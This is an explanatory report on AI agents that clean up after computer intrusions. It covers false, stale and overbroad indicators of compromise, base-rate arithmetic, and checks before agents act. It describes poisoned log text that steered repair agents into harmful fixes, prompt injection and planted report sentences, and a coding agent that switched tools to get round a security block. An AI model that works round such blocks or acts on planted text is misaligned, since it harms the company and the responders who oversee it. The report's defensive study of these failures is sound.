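# AI agents that clean up after intrusions at scale: false indicators, over-removal and reporting to human responders

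## Indicators, clean-up and the agents that now do it

Incident response is the work an organisation does after somebody has broken into its computers. Much of it is clean-up, in which defenders find every machine the attacker reached and remove whatever the attacker left there, such as a malicious file, an extra account, or a scheduled task that restarts the attacker's program every morning. They search using indicators of compromise ("indicators"), which are technical traces that suggest a break-in, such as a file's fingerprint or a network address. In a large company the search covers tens of thousands of machines, and security teams have started to hand parts of the work to AI agents, which here means language models that plan steps and carry them out through security tools.

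Clean-up can remove too much or too little. Over-removal means removing or disabling something legitimate, or more than the evidence justifies. An agent that deletes a harmless file from one laptop inconveniences one person, but the same deletion on every machine can stop the company from working. Incomplete removal leaves the attacker a way back in. Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely, because a defender who waits for better evidence before deleting also gives the attacker more time.

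### What counts as an indicator

Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, define indicators as observable artefacts relating to an attacker or the attacker's activities. That covers a lot of ground. These are the kinds that come up most in a clean-up:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
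| File hash | The SHA-256 value of a malicious installer |
| Network address | The IP address of a server from which the attacker sends commands |
| Domain | A name one letter away from the company's own, which the attacker registered last week |
| File path | A program in a temporary folder where the company installs nothing |
| Registry key | A new entry in Windows' store of settings that launches the attacker's program at log-in |
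| Account | An administrator account that nobody in the IT department created |
| Behaviour | A word processor that opens a command shell, which then contacts an outside server every minute |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one byte of the file changes the hash, so for practical purposes a hash match identifies the file exactly. But an attacker can make the old hash useless by recompiling the program. Paine and colleagues use a ranking called the Pyramid of Pain, which orders indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. Hashes are at the bottom, followed by network addresses and then domains. The attacker's methods are at the top, because changing them means working out a new way to attack. Indicators higher in the ranking stay useful for longer but are less precise.

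The indicators near the bottom arrive in the largest numbers. In January 2023 AlienVault, an open community for sharing indicators, held about 5.5 million SHA-256 hashes and 65 million domain names, but only 631 entries that described the methods of whole attacker groups. So most of the indicators a machine can search for quickly are also ones an attacker can easily discard. A hash also can't show whether the file it identifies is harmful, which matters a great deal for automatic clean-up.

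An indicator found on a machine is evidence of compromise, but not proof. Paine and colleagues give the example of a machine that connects to a server known for controlling hijacked computers. The connection may be a sign of compromise, but the server could itself be a hijacked machine that still does its ordinary job, so the connection could also be legitimate. How a defender should respond therefore depends on the context that came with the indicator, such as who was using it, at what stage of an attack, and when it was last seen. With good context, a defender can choose between logging the event, watching it and blocking it outright. Paine and colleagues consider an indicator without context to be of little use. Indicators also go stale or turn out to have been wrong from the start.

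### From detection to recovery

Responders, the people in charge of handling an intrusion, divide the work into phases.

The first step is detection, usually when a tool raises an alarm. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Alerts from the security software on individual machines trigger a response in 86% of teams, alerts from the central log system in 78%, and reports from ordinary users in 77%.

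Containment limits the attacker's reach, for example by cutting a machine off the network or locking a stolen account. Removal deletes or disables the files, accounts, scheduled tasks and running processes the attacker left behind. Recovery repairs the damage, for example by restoring files, reinstalling machines and changing passwords. Together, these three steps make up remediation. They don't always run in order, because removal can turn up new indicators. A responder deleting one malicious file may find a second beside it, take its hash and then have to search for that hash on every other machine.

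This work relies mainly on two tools. The endpoint program, sold as "endpoint detection and response", runs on each laptop and server with enough privilege to watch and kill processes, delete files and isolate the machine. The central log system, usually called SIEM (security information and event management), collects records from those endpoints and from firewalls, mail servers and log-in services, so that a single query can cover the whole company.

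Some log systems can also send commands to the machines they monitor. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes one such design, in which a central manager dispatches commands and small programs on each machine execute them. A language model connected to this "active response" engine can trigger it directly. Because commands go out centrally, an agent with this connection can reach fifty thousand machines about as easily as one.

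### Scripts and agents

Security teams used automation before language models existed. Many of their playbooks are fixed scripts, such as "if this hash turns up, quarantine the file and open a ticket". A script does the same thing every time, and somebody can read it before it runs. But it will also quarantine a file that sits on four machines out of five, unless its author added a check for how common the file is. *AgentSOC* (2026), which presents a prototype agent system for security teams, describes the general problem that static playbooks adapt poorly when conditions change and do not reliably distinguish interventions with serious consequences from minor ones.

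An agent works in a loop. It observes the current state, such as an alert or a tool's output, selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result before choosing the next step (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*). The loop may run many times before the agent finishes.

Suppose a published report lists a file path as an indicator. A script deletes whatever it finds at that path, whereas an agent can first look up who signed the file, when it arrived and how many other machines have it, and may conclude that the file belongs to the accounting software. That is an advantage, but the same freedom lets the agent misread the evidence and write a command that no person has reviewed. Two runs on the same evidence can also end differently.

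Elastic, which sells a log system and runs agents in its own security team, uses a database query instead of a language model for any check that a query can settle. It says that calling a language model costs more, takes longer, and introduces invented facts, inconsistent reasoning and prompt injection (text that an attacker plants in the data for the model to take as an instruction).

Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents from January 2023 to March 2026. They concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

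### How far teams let agents act

Teams vary in how much they delegate to the model. Some only let it sort alerts and dismiss false alarms. Teams that trust it more let it investigate and recommend an action, or prepare the action and carry it out once a person has approved. Those that trust it most let it act without approval.

Most figures on how much autonomy security teams give AI come from companies that sell these products and have an interest in the results. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a vendor survey of more than 1,500 security professionals, reports that 14% of teams let AI act independently and take "some remediation actions". Another 70% let it act with human approval, and 13% only let it recommend actions. Among chief information security officers, 18% report high autonomy, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who work closer to the machines. The high-autonomy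 category is broad, covering both agents that may lock a single mailbox and agents that may delete files across the whole company.

Other surveys seem to disagree because they asked different questions. *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026), from another vendor, Torq, found that 72% of teams were comfortable with fully autonomous AI on incidents of medium severity and below, but this doesn't show how many teams use it that way. A survey by the vendor Dropzone AI, reported by Kelly (2026) in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, found 39% using AI for autonomous investigations, which change nothing on the machine under investigation. The same survey found that 55% of security alerts are never investigated, which helps to explain the interest in automation.

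A second SANS survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), is more useful here, though its author works at a security company. It found that 39% of practitioners use AI for automated incident response, but only 7% of those with AI in use call their deployment fully autonomous, and 37% were confident in its incident-response decisions without human involvement. About two thirds said that an AI security tool had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. Much of the use is also informal. In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow.

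Together, the surveys suggest that security teams now commonly use AI for investigation, but that only a minority yet let it remediate without a person's approval. None of the surveys measures how often an agent removes the wrong thing.

Practitioners are divided on whether the minority should grow. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, so some of the answers concern models that are now well out of date. One analyst thought automated actions were too risky. Another thought delay was the bigger risk, arguing that an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument is good for accounts but much weaker for a system file deleted from thousands of machines, some of which may no longer start. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000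 employees said automation was unavoidable at that scale, and had already deployed a language model for parts of incident response, including triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, where a single account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

Elastic has published a much fuller account of its own system, which covers thousands of laptops, servers and cloud machines. Each alert first goes through fixed queries, up to 16 of them for some alert types. If one shows that the activity came from known company equipment, the system closes the alert without using a model. For the remaining alerts, further queries gather background from more than 20 data sources. A first agent reads the result and gives a verdict with high or low confidence. Unless the verdict is a high-confidence false positive, the system opens a case and calls specialised agents, such as those for Windows,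 macOS and cloud services. These agents may record what happened but are instructed not to judge it. A last agent, which cannot look up new data about the incident, reads the whole case and writes a verdict and a numbered list of recommended actions.

Elastic reports that this cuts a 30-minute investigation to under three minutes. When the last agent is confident that an attack is real, the system can raise the priority of the case and message the analysts, who decide what to do. But the agents can close a case as a false alarm on their own, and if the attack was real, nobody will be looking for the attacker.

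Some products go further and act without waiting for a human. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports on an agent that, according to its maker, contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own. Locking an account is a containment step that is easy to reverse. Several research designs also let agents take only reversible actions without case-by-case human approval. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), the agent runs queries freely and may take reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second agent has checked its reasoning. More serious actions need a human analyst's approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an accountable person define in advance which reversible actions a machine may take at speed, because a person who has to approve every urgent action soon becomes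 a bottleneck that the organisation removes.

### A company with 50,000 machines

An invented case makes the difficulties easier to see. A company has 50,000 machines, and 20 of them carry a malicious software package that employees installed in the belief that it was a useful tool. A security firm has published a report on the package with 200 indicators. The company gives the list to its agent and tells it to find and clean every compromised machine. Four of the entries are worth knowing individually:

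- The hash of the malicious file itself.
- The hash of a legitimate library, a piece of shared code that came bundled with the malicious file. Ordinary software uses the same library, and 40,000 of the company's machines have it.
- The address of a shared web host, where the attacker rented space on a server that also carries many harmless websites.
- A file path with wildcards, `C:\Users\*\AppData\Local\*\update.exe`, in which each asterisk stands for any folder name. Plenty of ordinary desktop programs keep their own updater in just such a place.

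The base rate is the share of all machines that are compromised, here 20 out of 50,000, or 0.04%. Precision is the share of matching machines that are compromised. The library's hash matches 40,000 machines, including all 20 compromised ones, so its precision is 20 out of 40,000, or 0.05%, which is barely better than picking machines at random. An agent that isolated every match would cut off all 20 compromised machines, but also 39,980 healthy ones. If the agent deleted the library instead, it would break any programs that depend on that library.

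The malicious file's hash has the opposite weakness. Every match is almost certainly real, but the search misses recompiled copies. If the attacker has put one on five of the 20 machines, the search finds only 15, and a clean-up that stops there leaves the attacker with five. The agent can't tell any of this from the published list, where the good hash and the bad one are both 64-character strings, probably a few lines apart.

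The outcome for the company now depends on a series of steps. The first is how an entry like the library's hash gets into a published list of indicators. A person or the agent itself can check each indicator before anything changes on a machine. The agent then acts on files, accounts and whole machines, within any limits the company has set on its commands and on how many machines it may change at once. At some point it should stop and ask a responder. When it has finished, a responder has to work out from its report what it did across the 50,000 machines and whether the attacker is gone.

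## How an indicator comes to be false, stale or too broad

The library's hash in the invented case could have reached the published list without anyone making a mistake. An analyst at the security firm unpacks the malicious package, hashes every file inside and publishes the results. Each hash is correct, and each file arrived with the attack. Most bad indicators have similarly innocent origins, though attackers can also plant them.

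### Why durable indicators are less precise

A hash depends on every byte of a file, so it identifies that file precisely but stops matching if any byte changes. To write an indicator that survives recompiling, an analyst has to leave out the details that recompiling changes, and the resulting description fits more programs. Descriptions of attackers' methods last the longest and match the most broadly. "Uses an administration tool to run a command on another machine" will still describe an attacker who has replaced every file and server, because the attacker still has to do that task, but it also describes the IT department's routine work.

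Paine and colleagues give the user-agent string as an example in between. Programs send this short label to identify themselves to websites, and a defender can search for the label that an attacker's tool sends. But legitimate software may send the same label, either because the attacker copied it or because both programs use the same code. Paine and colleagues treat the trade-off as a general pattern and call for research to define it more exactly. Fragility also varies within one kind of indicator. A phishing attachment contains the theme and links of one campaign, so its hash may go out of date sooner than the hash of a tool the attacker uses once inside.

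The wildcard path in the invented case, `C:\Users\*\AppData\Local\*\update.exe`, has the same weakness. The asterisks keep the indicator working when the attacker picks a different folder, but they also make it match legitimate programs' updaters. It would catch the desktop app for Anthropic's Claude, for example. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), an analysis for the security vendor Intezer, reproduces records of a genuine installation in which the installer runs an `Update.exe` from a temporary folder under `AppData\Local`.

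Weak indicators are stronger evidence when they occur together. An `update.exe` in that folder means little by itself, but there is much more reason to act if the same machine also contacted the attacker's server.

### Tools and addresses that attackers share with everybody else

Attackers often use ordinary commercial software. The hash of a remote-control program that the attacker wrote is a very precise indicator, but the hash of a commercial remote-administration product is precise only in a company that doesn't use it. Where the company does use it, whether its presence points to an intrusion depends on who is running it and when. Use by support staff during working hours is probably legitimate, while use by somebody in accounting at midnight probably isn't. An agent that removed the product from every machine would also take away the tool the helpdesk uses to repair them.

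Network addresses have a similar problem. Paine and colleagues consider a server from which an attack downloads further programs. Its address is most precise as an indicator if the attacker owns the server, less precise if the server belongs to a cloud provider that regularly reassigns addresses, and least precise if it hosts someone else's working website that the attacker broke into. Addresses in general are becoming less specific because cloud services, proxies and internet providers' address-sharing equipment put more systems behind each one.

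An IP address on an indicator list can become false without anybody editing the list. If the attacker stops paying for the address and the provider assigns it to a legitimate business, the agent will treat machines that connect to that business as compromised, so old addresses tend to cause over-removal. An old file hash does no harm to healthy machines, because the file it identifies is still malicious. But it won't match a version the attacker has recompiled, so old hashes tend to cause incomplete removal.

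### Copying errors and lost context

In the experience of Paine and colleagues, transcription errors are common during busy incidents. The effect of an error depends on the kind of indicator. A hash with one wrong character matches no file, so the search finds nothing and the malicious file stays. An address with one wrong digit belongs to somebody else. A file path missing its last part names a whole folder, and a deletion program given that path could delete everything in it.

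A company that has suffered a break-in may also remove context on purpose. It may not want others to know the details, so it shares the indicators without describing how the attacker used them. Paine and colleagues have seen sharers hold back more in larger groups, and in groups whose members don't trust each other much. The lists that reach the most defenders may therefore come with the least explanation. In the invented case, the analyst might well have noted that the library was legitimate, but if the company shared only the hash, the agent can't recover that note from the list.

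### What the published lists contain

Companies subscribe to lists of indicators, called feeds. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues studied 47 feeds of network addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, which they collected hourly from December 2017 to July 2018. Nobody has a complete record of which addresses are malicious, so they couldn't measure accuracy directly. Instead, they compiled a set of addresses that plainly don't belong in such a feed and counted how many appeared. That count is the minimum number of errors, and the true number could be much higher.

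They found that:

- 33 of the 47 feeds contained at least one address that no internet traffic could have reached at the time, and in 13 feeds these made up more than 1% of the entries. One spam feed probably included them deliberately.
- 12 feeds contained reserved addresses, such as those for private networks, which never belong to a server on the public internet.
- 21 feeds contained addresses of very popular websites. One had the address of GitHub, where programmers share code, and another that of the file-storage service Dropbox.
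- A few feeds contained many addresses of content delivery networks, which serve pages for hundreds of thousands of websites from shared machines. One paid feed of malware servers added 217,073 addresses during the study, of which 3,489 were of this kind.

The hash feeds looked cleaner, with less than 1% of the hashes in each belonging to known legitimate software. But those few included Microsoft Office files, Windows service packs and `calc.exe`, the Windows calculator. Li and colleagues suggest that some malware hides inside a running legitimate program, which users then report.

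The share of bad entries in a feed, even when it is less than 1%, is a poor guide to the damage they would do in a clean-up. Suppose that only the library's hash was wrong in the invented case and the other 199 indicators were correct. The list would be 99.5% correct, but the search would still match 40,000 machines, because a single wrong entry for a file that almost everybody has can outweigh all the correct ones.

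The feeds also differed in how long they kept indicators. One feed of malware servers kept over 99% of its entries for the whole study, while another dropped over 70% within six days. When Li and colleagues compared the feeds with copies from 2016, three feeds of malware servers still shared more than 40% of their entries with the older copies, though some of those servers may well have remained malicious. Some feeds attach an expiry date to each entry, but others only list what somebody saw on a given day, so the customer has to decide when to discard it.

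Paying more for indicators doesn't obviously help. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a part of the market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both said they tracked the same 22 groups of attackers. On average, only 2.5% of the file hashes for those groups, 2.8% of the network addresses and 4.0% of the domains appeared in both vendors' lists. When an indicator appeared in both, one vendor listed it on average more than a month after the other, although that figure comes from only 44 indicators.

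Either each vendor misses most of what these groups leave behind, or many of the entries are wrong, and the comparison doesn't show which. If the vendors do miss most of it, an agent that searches for one vendor's indicators and finds nothing has little evidence that the groups left nothing behind. In 14 interviews with customers, security professionals praised small, selective feeds because false alarms waste their time, and they seemed hardly worried about what such feeds leave out.

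These two studies are old, but newer work on detection rules points the same way. A YARA rule describes a pattern of text or bytes inside a file, so it can catch recompiled copies that a hash misses. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) assessed 14,595 rules that at least three public collections had adopted. The rules averaged 99.45 out of 100 on a check of how well they were written, yet some produced hundreds of false positives when run, in one case 1,337. Many of the collections also look abandoned. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a median of 782 days without activity across 1,853 of them.

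### What language models get wrong when they extract indicators

An agent may receive a long written report instead of a list of indicators and have to pick them out itself.

Older tools extract indicators from reports by matching patterns, so they treat any text shaped like a domain as a domain. Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Reliable Indicators*, ran such a tool on ten reports in which two analysts had confirmed 517 indicators. It missed nine and added 126 false ones. Of the false ones, 52 were real but harmless, such as github.com and 1.1.1.1, the address of a public server that looks up domain names. The tool also mistook parts of file paths, such as "do.zip", for domains. AlienVault's entries for the same ten reports included 64 false indicators and lacked 67 confirmed ones.

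A language model should do better because it can read the sentence around an address. Early results showed precision between 83% and 97%, but on passages of only 18 to 106 words, as Qian (2026) notes in *From Unreliable to Usable*. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that output gets worse as reports approach their real length, partly because a long report can seem to contradict itself when a model takes a sentence out of context.

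Qian tested two cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and the more capable GPT-6.1-Sol on 315 full-length reports. The models had to name the attacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques in each report. They found 81% to 99% of the right answers, but only 3% to 34% of what they extracted was correct. GPT-6.1-Sol had the same problem, and only about one in eighteen of its answers on vulnerabilities was right. The cheap models' average stated confidence was above 80%.

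The scoring was strict because the answer key listed only the main items for each attack. About a fifth of the errors were relevant items that the key left out. Two thirds were background mentions, which the report discussed without saying that this attacker had used them. The models mostly copied these names correctly but missed that they weren't tied to the attack. Only 1.2% of the errors had no support in the text, so fabrication explains very few of them.

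Qian didn't test hashes or addresses, which may be easier, but the same confusion occurs with them too. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that builds threat reports from social media posts. Two security engineers audited 1,000 of its reports and found that about 4% contained an unsupported indicator. They judged 20 reports to be false alarms, and in 12 of those the system had listed the website of a security vendor, news outlet or reference source as the attacker's.

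Asking a model how sure it is doesn't help much in judging whether its answer is right, but asking the same question five times and counting how often an answer recurs works better. Of the attacker groups that DeepSeek-V4-Flash named, 32% were correct overall, compared with half of the 30% it named most consistently. Qian concludes that people can use such scores to decide what to review first, but not to establish what is true. Froudakis and colleagues used a model in roughly that role. It labelled each indicator and explained why, and an analyst then confirmed or corrected the label. This cut the analysts' time by 43% compared with labelling by hand.

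A model is more likely to invent indicators when it extracts them from malicious code instead of prose, because attackers scramble the code to hide its addresses. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested five models and found invented indicators in 4.8% of Gemini's output, under 0.25% for ChatGPT and Anthropic's model, and none for Grok and Cohere's. When a model couldn't decode the code, it tended to give a private network address. Companies use private addresses for their own equipment, so an agent that acted on the guess could isolate the company's printer or mail server.

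*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), a similar test on malicious scripts, also found copies of real indicators with a few characters changed or the end cut off. Stronger models made fewer obvious errors, but their remaining errors were more believable and therefore harder for an analyst to catch.

### Behaviour that ordinary software has taken up

Behavioural indicators can go stale when legitimate software starts to behave like an attacker, even though these indicators are supposed to last because attackers find it hard to change their methods. This happened in 2026 with coding agents, AI programs that write and run code on developers' machines.

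Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of records from Windows machines in June 2026. Of the cases in which a rule blocked a coding agent's activity, counted by machine, 56.2% involved rules against stealing passwords and 28.8% involved rules against running suspicious programs. One widely used add-on decrypts saved browser data, as a password thief would, so that the agent can operate the browser. In another case, Sophos' software blocked OpenAI's Codex when it tried to download the ordinary installer for the Python programming language with a built-in Windows tool that attackers misuse for downloads. Codex tried several variations over ten minutes, then switched to a different tool that attackers also misuse. Sophos points out that changing tools after a block used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script. Coding agents also set off a rule, more than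 five years old, that looks for an odd command format attackers once used as a disguise.

Fishbein examined a much larger set of about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers. Only 0.43% of them, about 73,000, involved AI tools, but their monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these alerts, 94.1% were harmless activity, 5.8% were real risks without a break-in, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks. None of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent. Several customers had alerts for ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, because somebody had installed the genuine Claude app.

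Both companies sell security products, and Intezer's business is sorting alerts automatically, so it benefits if people believe there are too many alerts to handle by hand. Sophos calls its figures a short first pass. Still, the examples are specific, and they suggest that a clean-up agent searching for "programs that read saved passwords and then download something" would now match the activity of many software developers.

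However, exempting coding agents from the rules would be a mistake. Fishbein describes one that wrote every password stored on a Mac to a temporary file to read a single entry. Many users also turn off the prompts that make a coding agent ask before it acts, and in at least one known attack, this let malicious code run freely. A clean-up agent that dismisses everything a coding agent started will miss an attacker who works through one.

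AI detectors can also mistake legitimate activity for an attack. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 of the system's alerts and found 80.1% correct. Many of the false alarms came from administrators whose ordinary work resembled an attack.

### Planted indicators and planted log entries

An attacker who knows that defenders delete whatever is on a list can try to get a harmless item added to it. For example, the attacker could submit the hash of a common system file so that defenders delete that file from their own machines. Some feeds take submissions from ordinary users and organisations, and Li and colleagues note that the origin of an entry can get lost when a service merges many sources. An entry for GitHub's address looks the same whether someone added it by mistake or deliberately, so counts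 of wrong entries can't show how often attackers do this.

Written reports are open to the same trick. In 45 cases where a model had answered with high confidence, Qian added to the report one false sentence crediting the finding to somebody or something else. The model changed its answer in 95.6% to 100% of these cases. Even when the added sentence mentioned a made-up vulnerability and said it was unrelated to the attack, the models linked the two in up to 26.7% of cases.

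An attacker can also get text to the agent through the company's own logs. A web server may record a faulty request, including words that the sender chose. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested what happens when an agent that repairs IT systems reads such records. The planted text offered a believable but false explanation of the errors and a harmful fix, such as going back to an old version of a program with a known security hole. It gave the agent no orders.

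Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials with three test applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful fixes. In about 90% of the trials, the agent proposed or carried out the attacker's fix. GPT-4.1 was somewhat more resistant than GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so current ones may be more resistant still. The researchers also planted standard prompt injections, which are explicit instructions to do something else. All of these failed, and the agent recognised the tampering in about half of the cases. A false diagnosis is harder to spot because it looks like the information the agent was searching for.

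Three existing detectors of prompt injection, including products from Microsoft and Meta, consistently missed the planted text. Pasquini and colleagues then built a defence that masks text from public entry points instead of trying to recognise attacks. Before the agent goes into service, a program sends a harmless marker through every public entry point it can find and notes where the marker appears in the logs. It then replaces any text in those places with a neutral label such as "User#12" before the agent reads the logs. None of the attacks succeeded against this defence. It can still fail if the setup misses an entry point, or if the attacker can tamper with something else the agent relies on, such as its tools.

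Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to carry over to security operations, though they didn't test it there. A clean-up may well be harder to protect, because the attacker in their tests had no access to the company's systems, whereas an intruder has already been inside and may have written to the logs directly. The defence also depends on outsiders' text being of little use for finding the fault. In a clean-up, much of that text is evidence, because the attacker chose the file names, the domains and the commands. An ordinary program could still compare the hidden values with the list of indicators, but the agent would have to judge a file without seeing what the attacker called it.

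## Checking indicators before an agent may act on them

The company will receive some bad indicators however carefully it picks its sources, so it has to check every indicator before its agent changes anything. How strict the checks need to be depends mainly on how rare compromised machines are. When nearly every machine is healthy, even a very accurate test flags mostly healthy ones.

### Precision and the base rate

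In the invented company, 20 of the 50,000 machines are compromised. Suppose a test catches 95% of compromised machines and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It flags 19 of the 20 compromised machines and about 50 of the 49,980 clean ones. Only 19 of the roughly 69 flagged machines are compromised, a precision of about 28%. An agent that wiped every flagged machine would wipe more than two clean machines for each compromised one.

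The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which turns the chance that a compromised machine matches into the chance that a matching machine is compromised. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate (the share of compromised machines that the test flags) and *f* the false-positive rate (the share of clean machines that it flags). Then *b* × *d* of all machines are compromised and flagged, and (1 − *b*) × *f* are clean and flagged, so:

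precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Because *b* is tiny, precision depends much more on the false-positive rate *f* than on the detection rate *d*. Perfect detection would raise precision only to 29%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 43%. To reach 95%, the test could flag no more than one healthy machine in the company.

Axelsson (2000) made this argument about intrusion alarms in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector misses nothing but wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still care about the alarms. A recent survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue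 Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), still lists this problem among the main causes of alert fatigue.

Axelsson was not worried about records that raise no alarm, since almost all of them are harmless. Almost all of the company's unflagged machines are harmless too, with only one in 49,931 compromised, but if the clean-up misses that one, the attacker can use it to get back into the others.

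### When a second check helps

Suppose the company then runs a second, independent check on the 69 flagged machines, which confirms 90% of the compromised ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the clean ones. On average, it confirms about 17 compromised machines and half a clean one, which raises precision to about 97%. But the two checks together miss nearly three of the 20 compromised machines, while the first alone missed one, so flagged machines that the second check doesn't confirm still need monitoring.

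Real second checks may be weaker than this. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates security incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real incidents but rejected only 73.4% of the false alarms. If it did equally well on the 69 flagged machines, it would correctly confirm about 18 as compromised and wrongly confirm about 13 clean ones, a precision of 58%. *SIR-Bench* says human analysts recognise 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but these are rough estimates of typical performance, not results from the same test.

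The calculation also assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. The bundled library's hash matches 40,000 machines, and a second tool that searches for the same hash will match the same 40,000, so repeating the search leaves precision at 0.05%. Partly related errors also lower precision. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the 50 clean machines instead of 1%, precision would be 41%.

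Asking a model to review its own answer isn't an independent check either. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on GPT-4.1, an old model, on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a recorded attack. An agent that reviewed its own verdicts corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 right answers to wrong ones. Another agent, which wrote its own questions to check its verdicts, corrected 25 mistakes but made 132 right answers wrong. The self-reviewing agent usually changed its verdicts without finding any new records.

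Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that separates these jobs. One agent commits to a verdict, a challenger sees the evidence but not that agent's private reasoning, and a judge decides between them or asks for more evidence. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best of the simpler designs.

That is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and never fired on harmless activity in the sample, so a query for those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts. Attacks also made up 18% of the alerts. The system's scores imply that it wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If its error rates stayed the same but only 0.04% of alerts were attacks, about 3% of the alerts it escalated would be real attacks.

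### Format and origin

The simplest check is whether the indicator is well formed. A SHA-256 hash has exactly 64 characters, all digits or letters from a to f, so a program can reject one that was cut short in copying. It can also reject private network addresses and file paths that point to a whole folder. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* puts such a check just before the action. A program compares each value from the model with a strict pattern for its type before building a command. These checks can still pass a wrong indicator, such as a hash with one incorrect character or the address of an innocent business.

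The company should be able to trace each indicator to the file or log record it came from, especially when a model extracted the indicator. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models the raw records of 45 malware runs. Between 51% and 78% of the indicators the models reported were right, and the models found only 25% to 31% of those that two analysts had labelled. They tended to pick values that looked malicious and overlook ordinary-looking ones, such as a path in a legitimate program's folder that the malware had changed. An agent acting on such a list could remove the wrong things and still leave most of the attacker's files behind.

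The value of a second source also depends on where it got the indicator. If two feeds list the same address because one copied it from the other, they count as only one observation.

### Age and expiry

Many indicators arrive in STIX, a file format standardized by OASIS and corrected in *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025). Every STIX indicator has a start date (`valid_from`), but the end date (`valid_until`) and the confidence score, from 0 to 100, are optional. The sample indicator in Elastic's *Custom Threat Intelligence*, a guide to importing such files, is a file hash with a 2015 start date but no end date or confidence score, so an agent that relied only on end dates would never retire it.

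An indicator with a high confidence score can still have low precision. The security firm could justifiably give the library's hash a score of 100, since the file did come with the attack, but the score can't reflect how many of this company's machines have the library.

In 2017, Andras asked on the STIX mailing list whether information should be used for automation once it is no longer valid. An agent usually should not remove anything on the basis of an expired indicator, but an expired address is still useful for searching old logs. If a laptop contacted the address in March, the agent needs to know whether the attacker controlled the address then. The agent should therefore compare the validity dates with the date of the connection, not today's date.

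A fixed expiry date is crude, since an address doesn't become worthless overnight. Paine and colleagues recommend that automated systems lower the confidence gradually, so that an ageing indicator can still contribute to a detection but can't decide it alone. A simple decay model halves the score at a fixed interval:

score now = starting score × 0.5^(age / half-life)

With a half-life of seven days, an address whose score starts at 80 falls to 40 after a week and 10 after three weeks. The right half-life depends on the kind of indicator, and a malicious file's hash needs a much longer one than an address. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied network alerts at an American supercomputing centre and found that about 75% of attacking addresses were active on only one day. That suggests a short half-life for addresses, although most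 of these attackers were only scanning for weaknesses, and the centre's own blocking may have stopped some of them sooner.

An indicator that was wrong from the start should be withdrawn rather than left to age out. STIX lets a publisher revoke an indicator, but *3.4 Versioning*, a section of the older STIX 2.0 standard, allows only the indicator's creator to do so. If the company finds that the library is legitimate, it has to record that in its own system and ask the security firm to correct the list.

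### Known-good lists

The company can also compare each indicator with lists of things that are probably legitimate. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing indicators, maintains such "warning lists". They include the address ranges of Amazon's cloud and of the content delivery network Akamai, and a list of the 1,000 most visited websites. MISP can show a warning beside a matching indicator or filter the indicator out. These lists are also useful for checking a model's output. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* sorts the false indicators that models produce into ten categories, one of which is harmless shared services.

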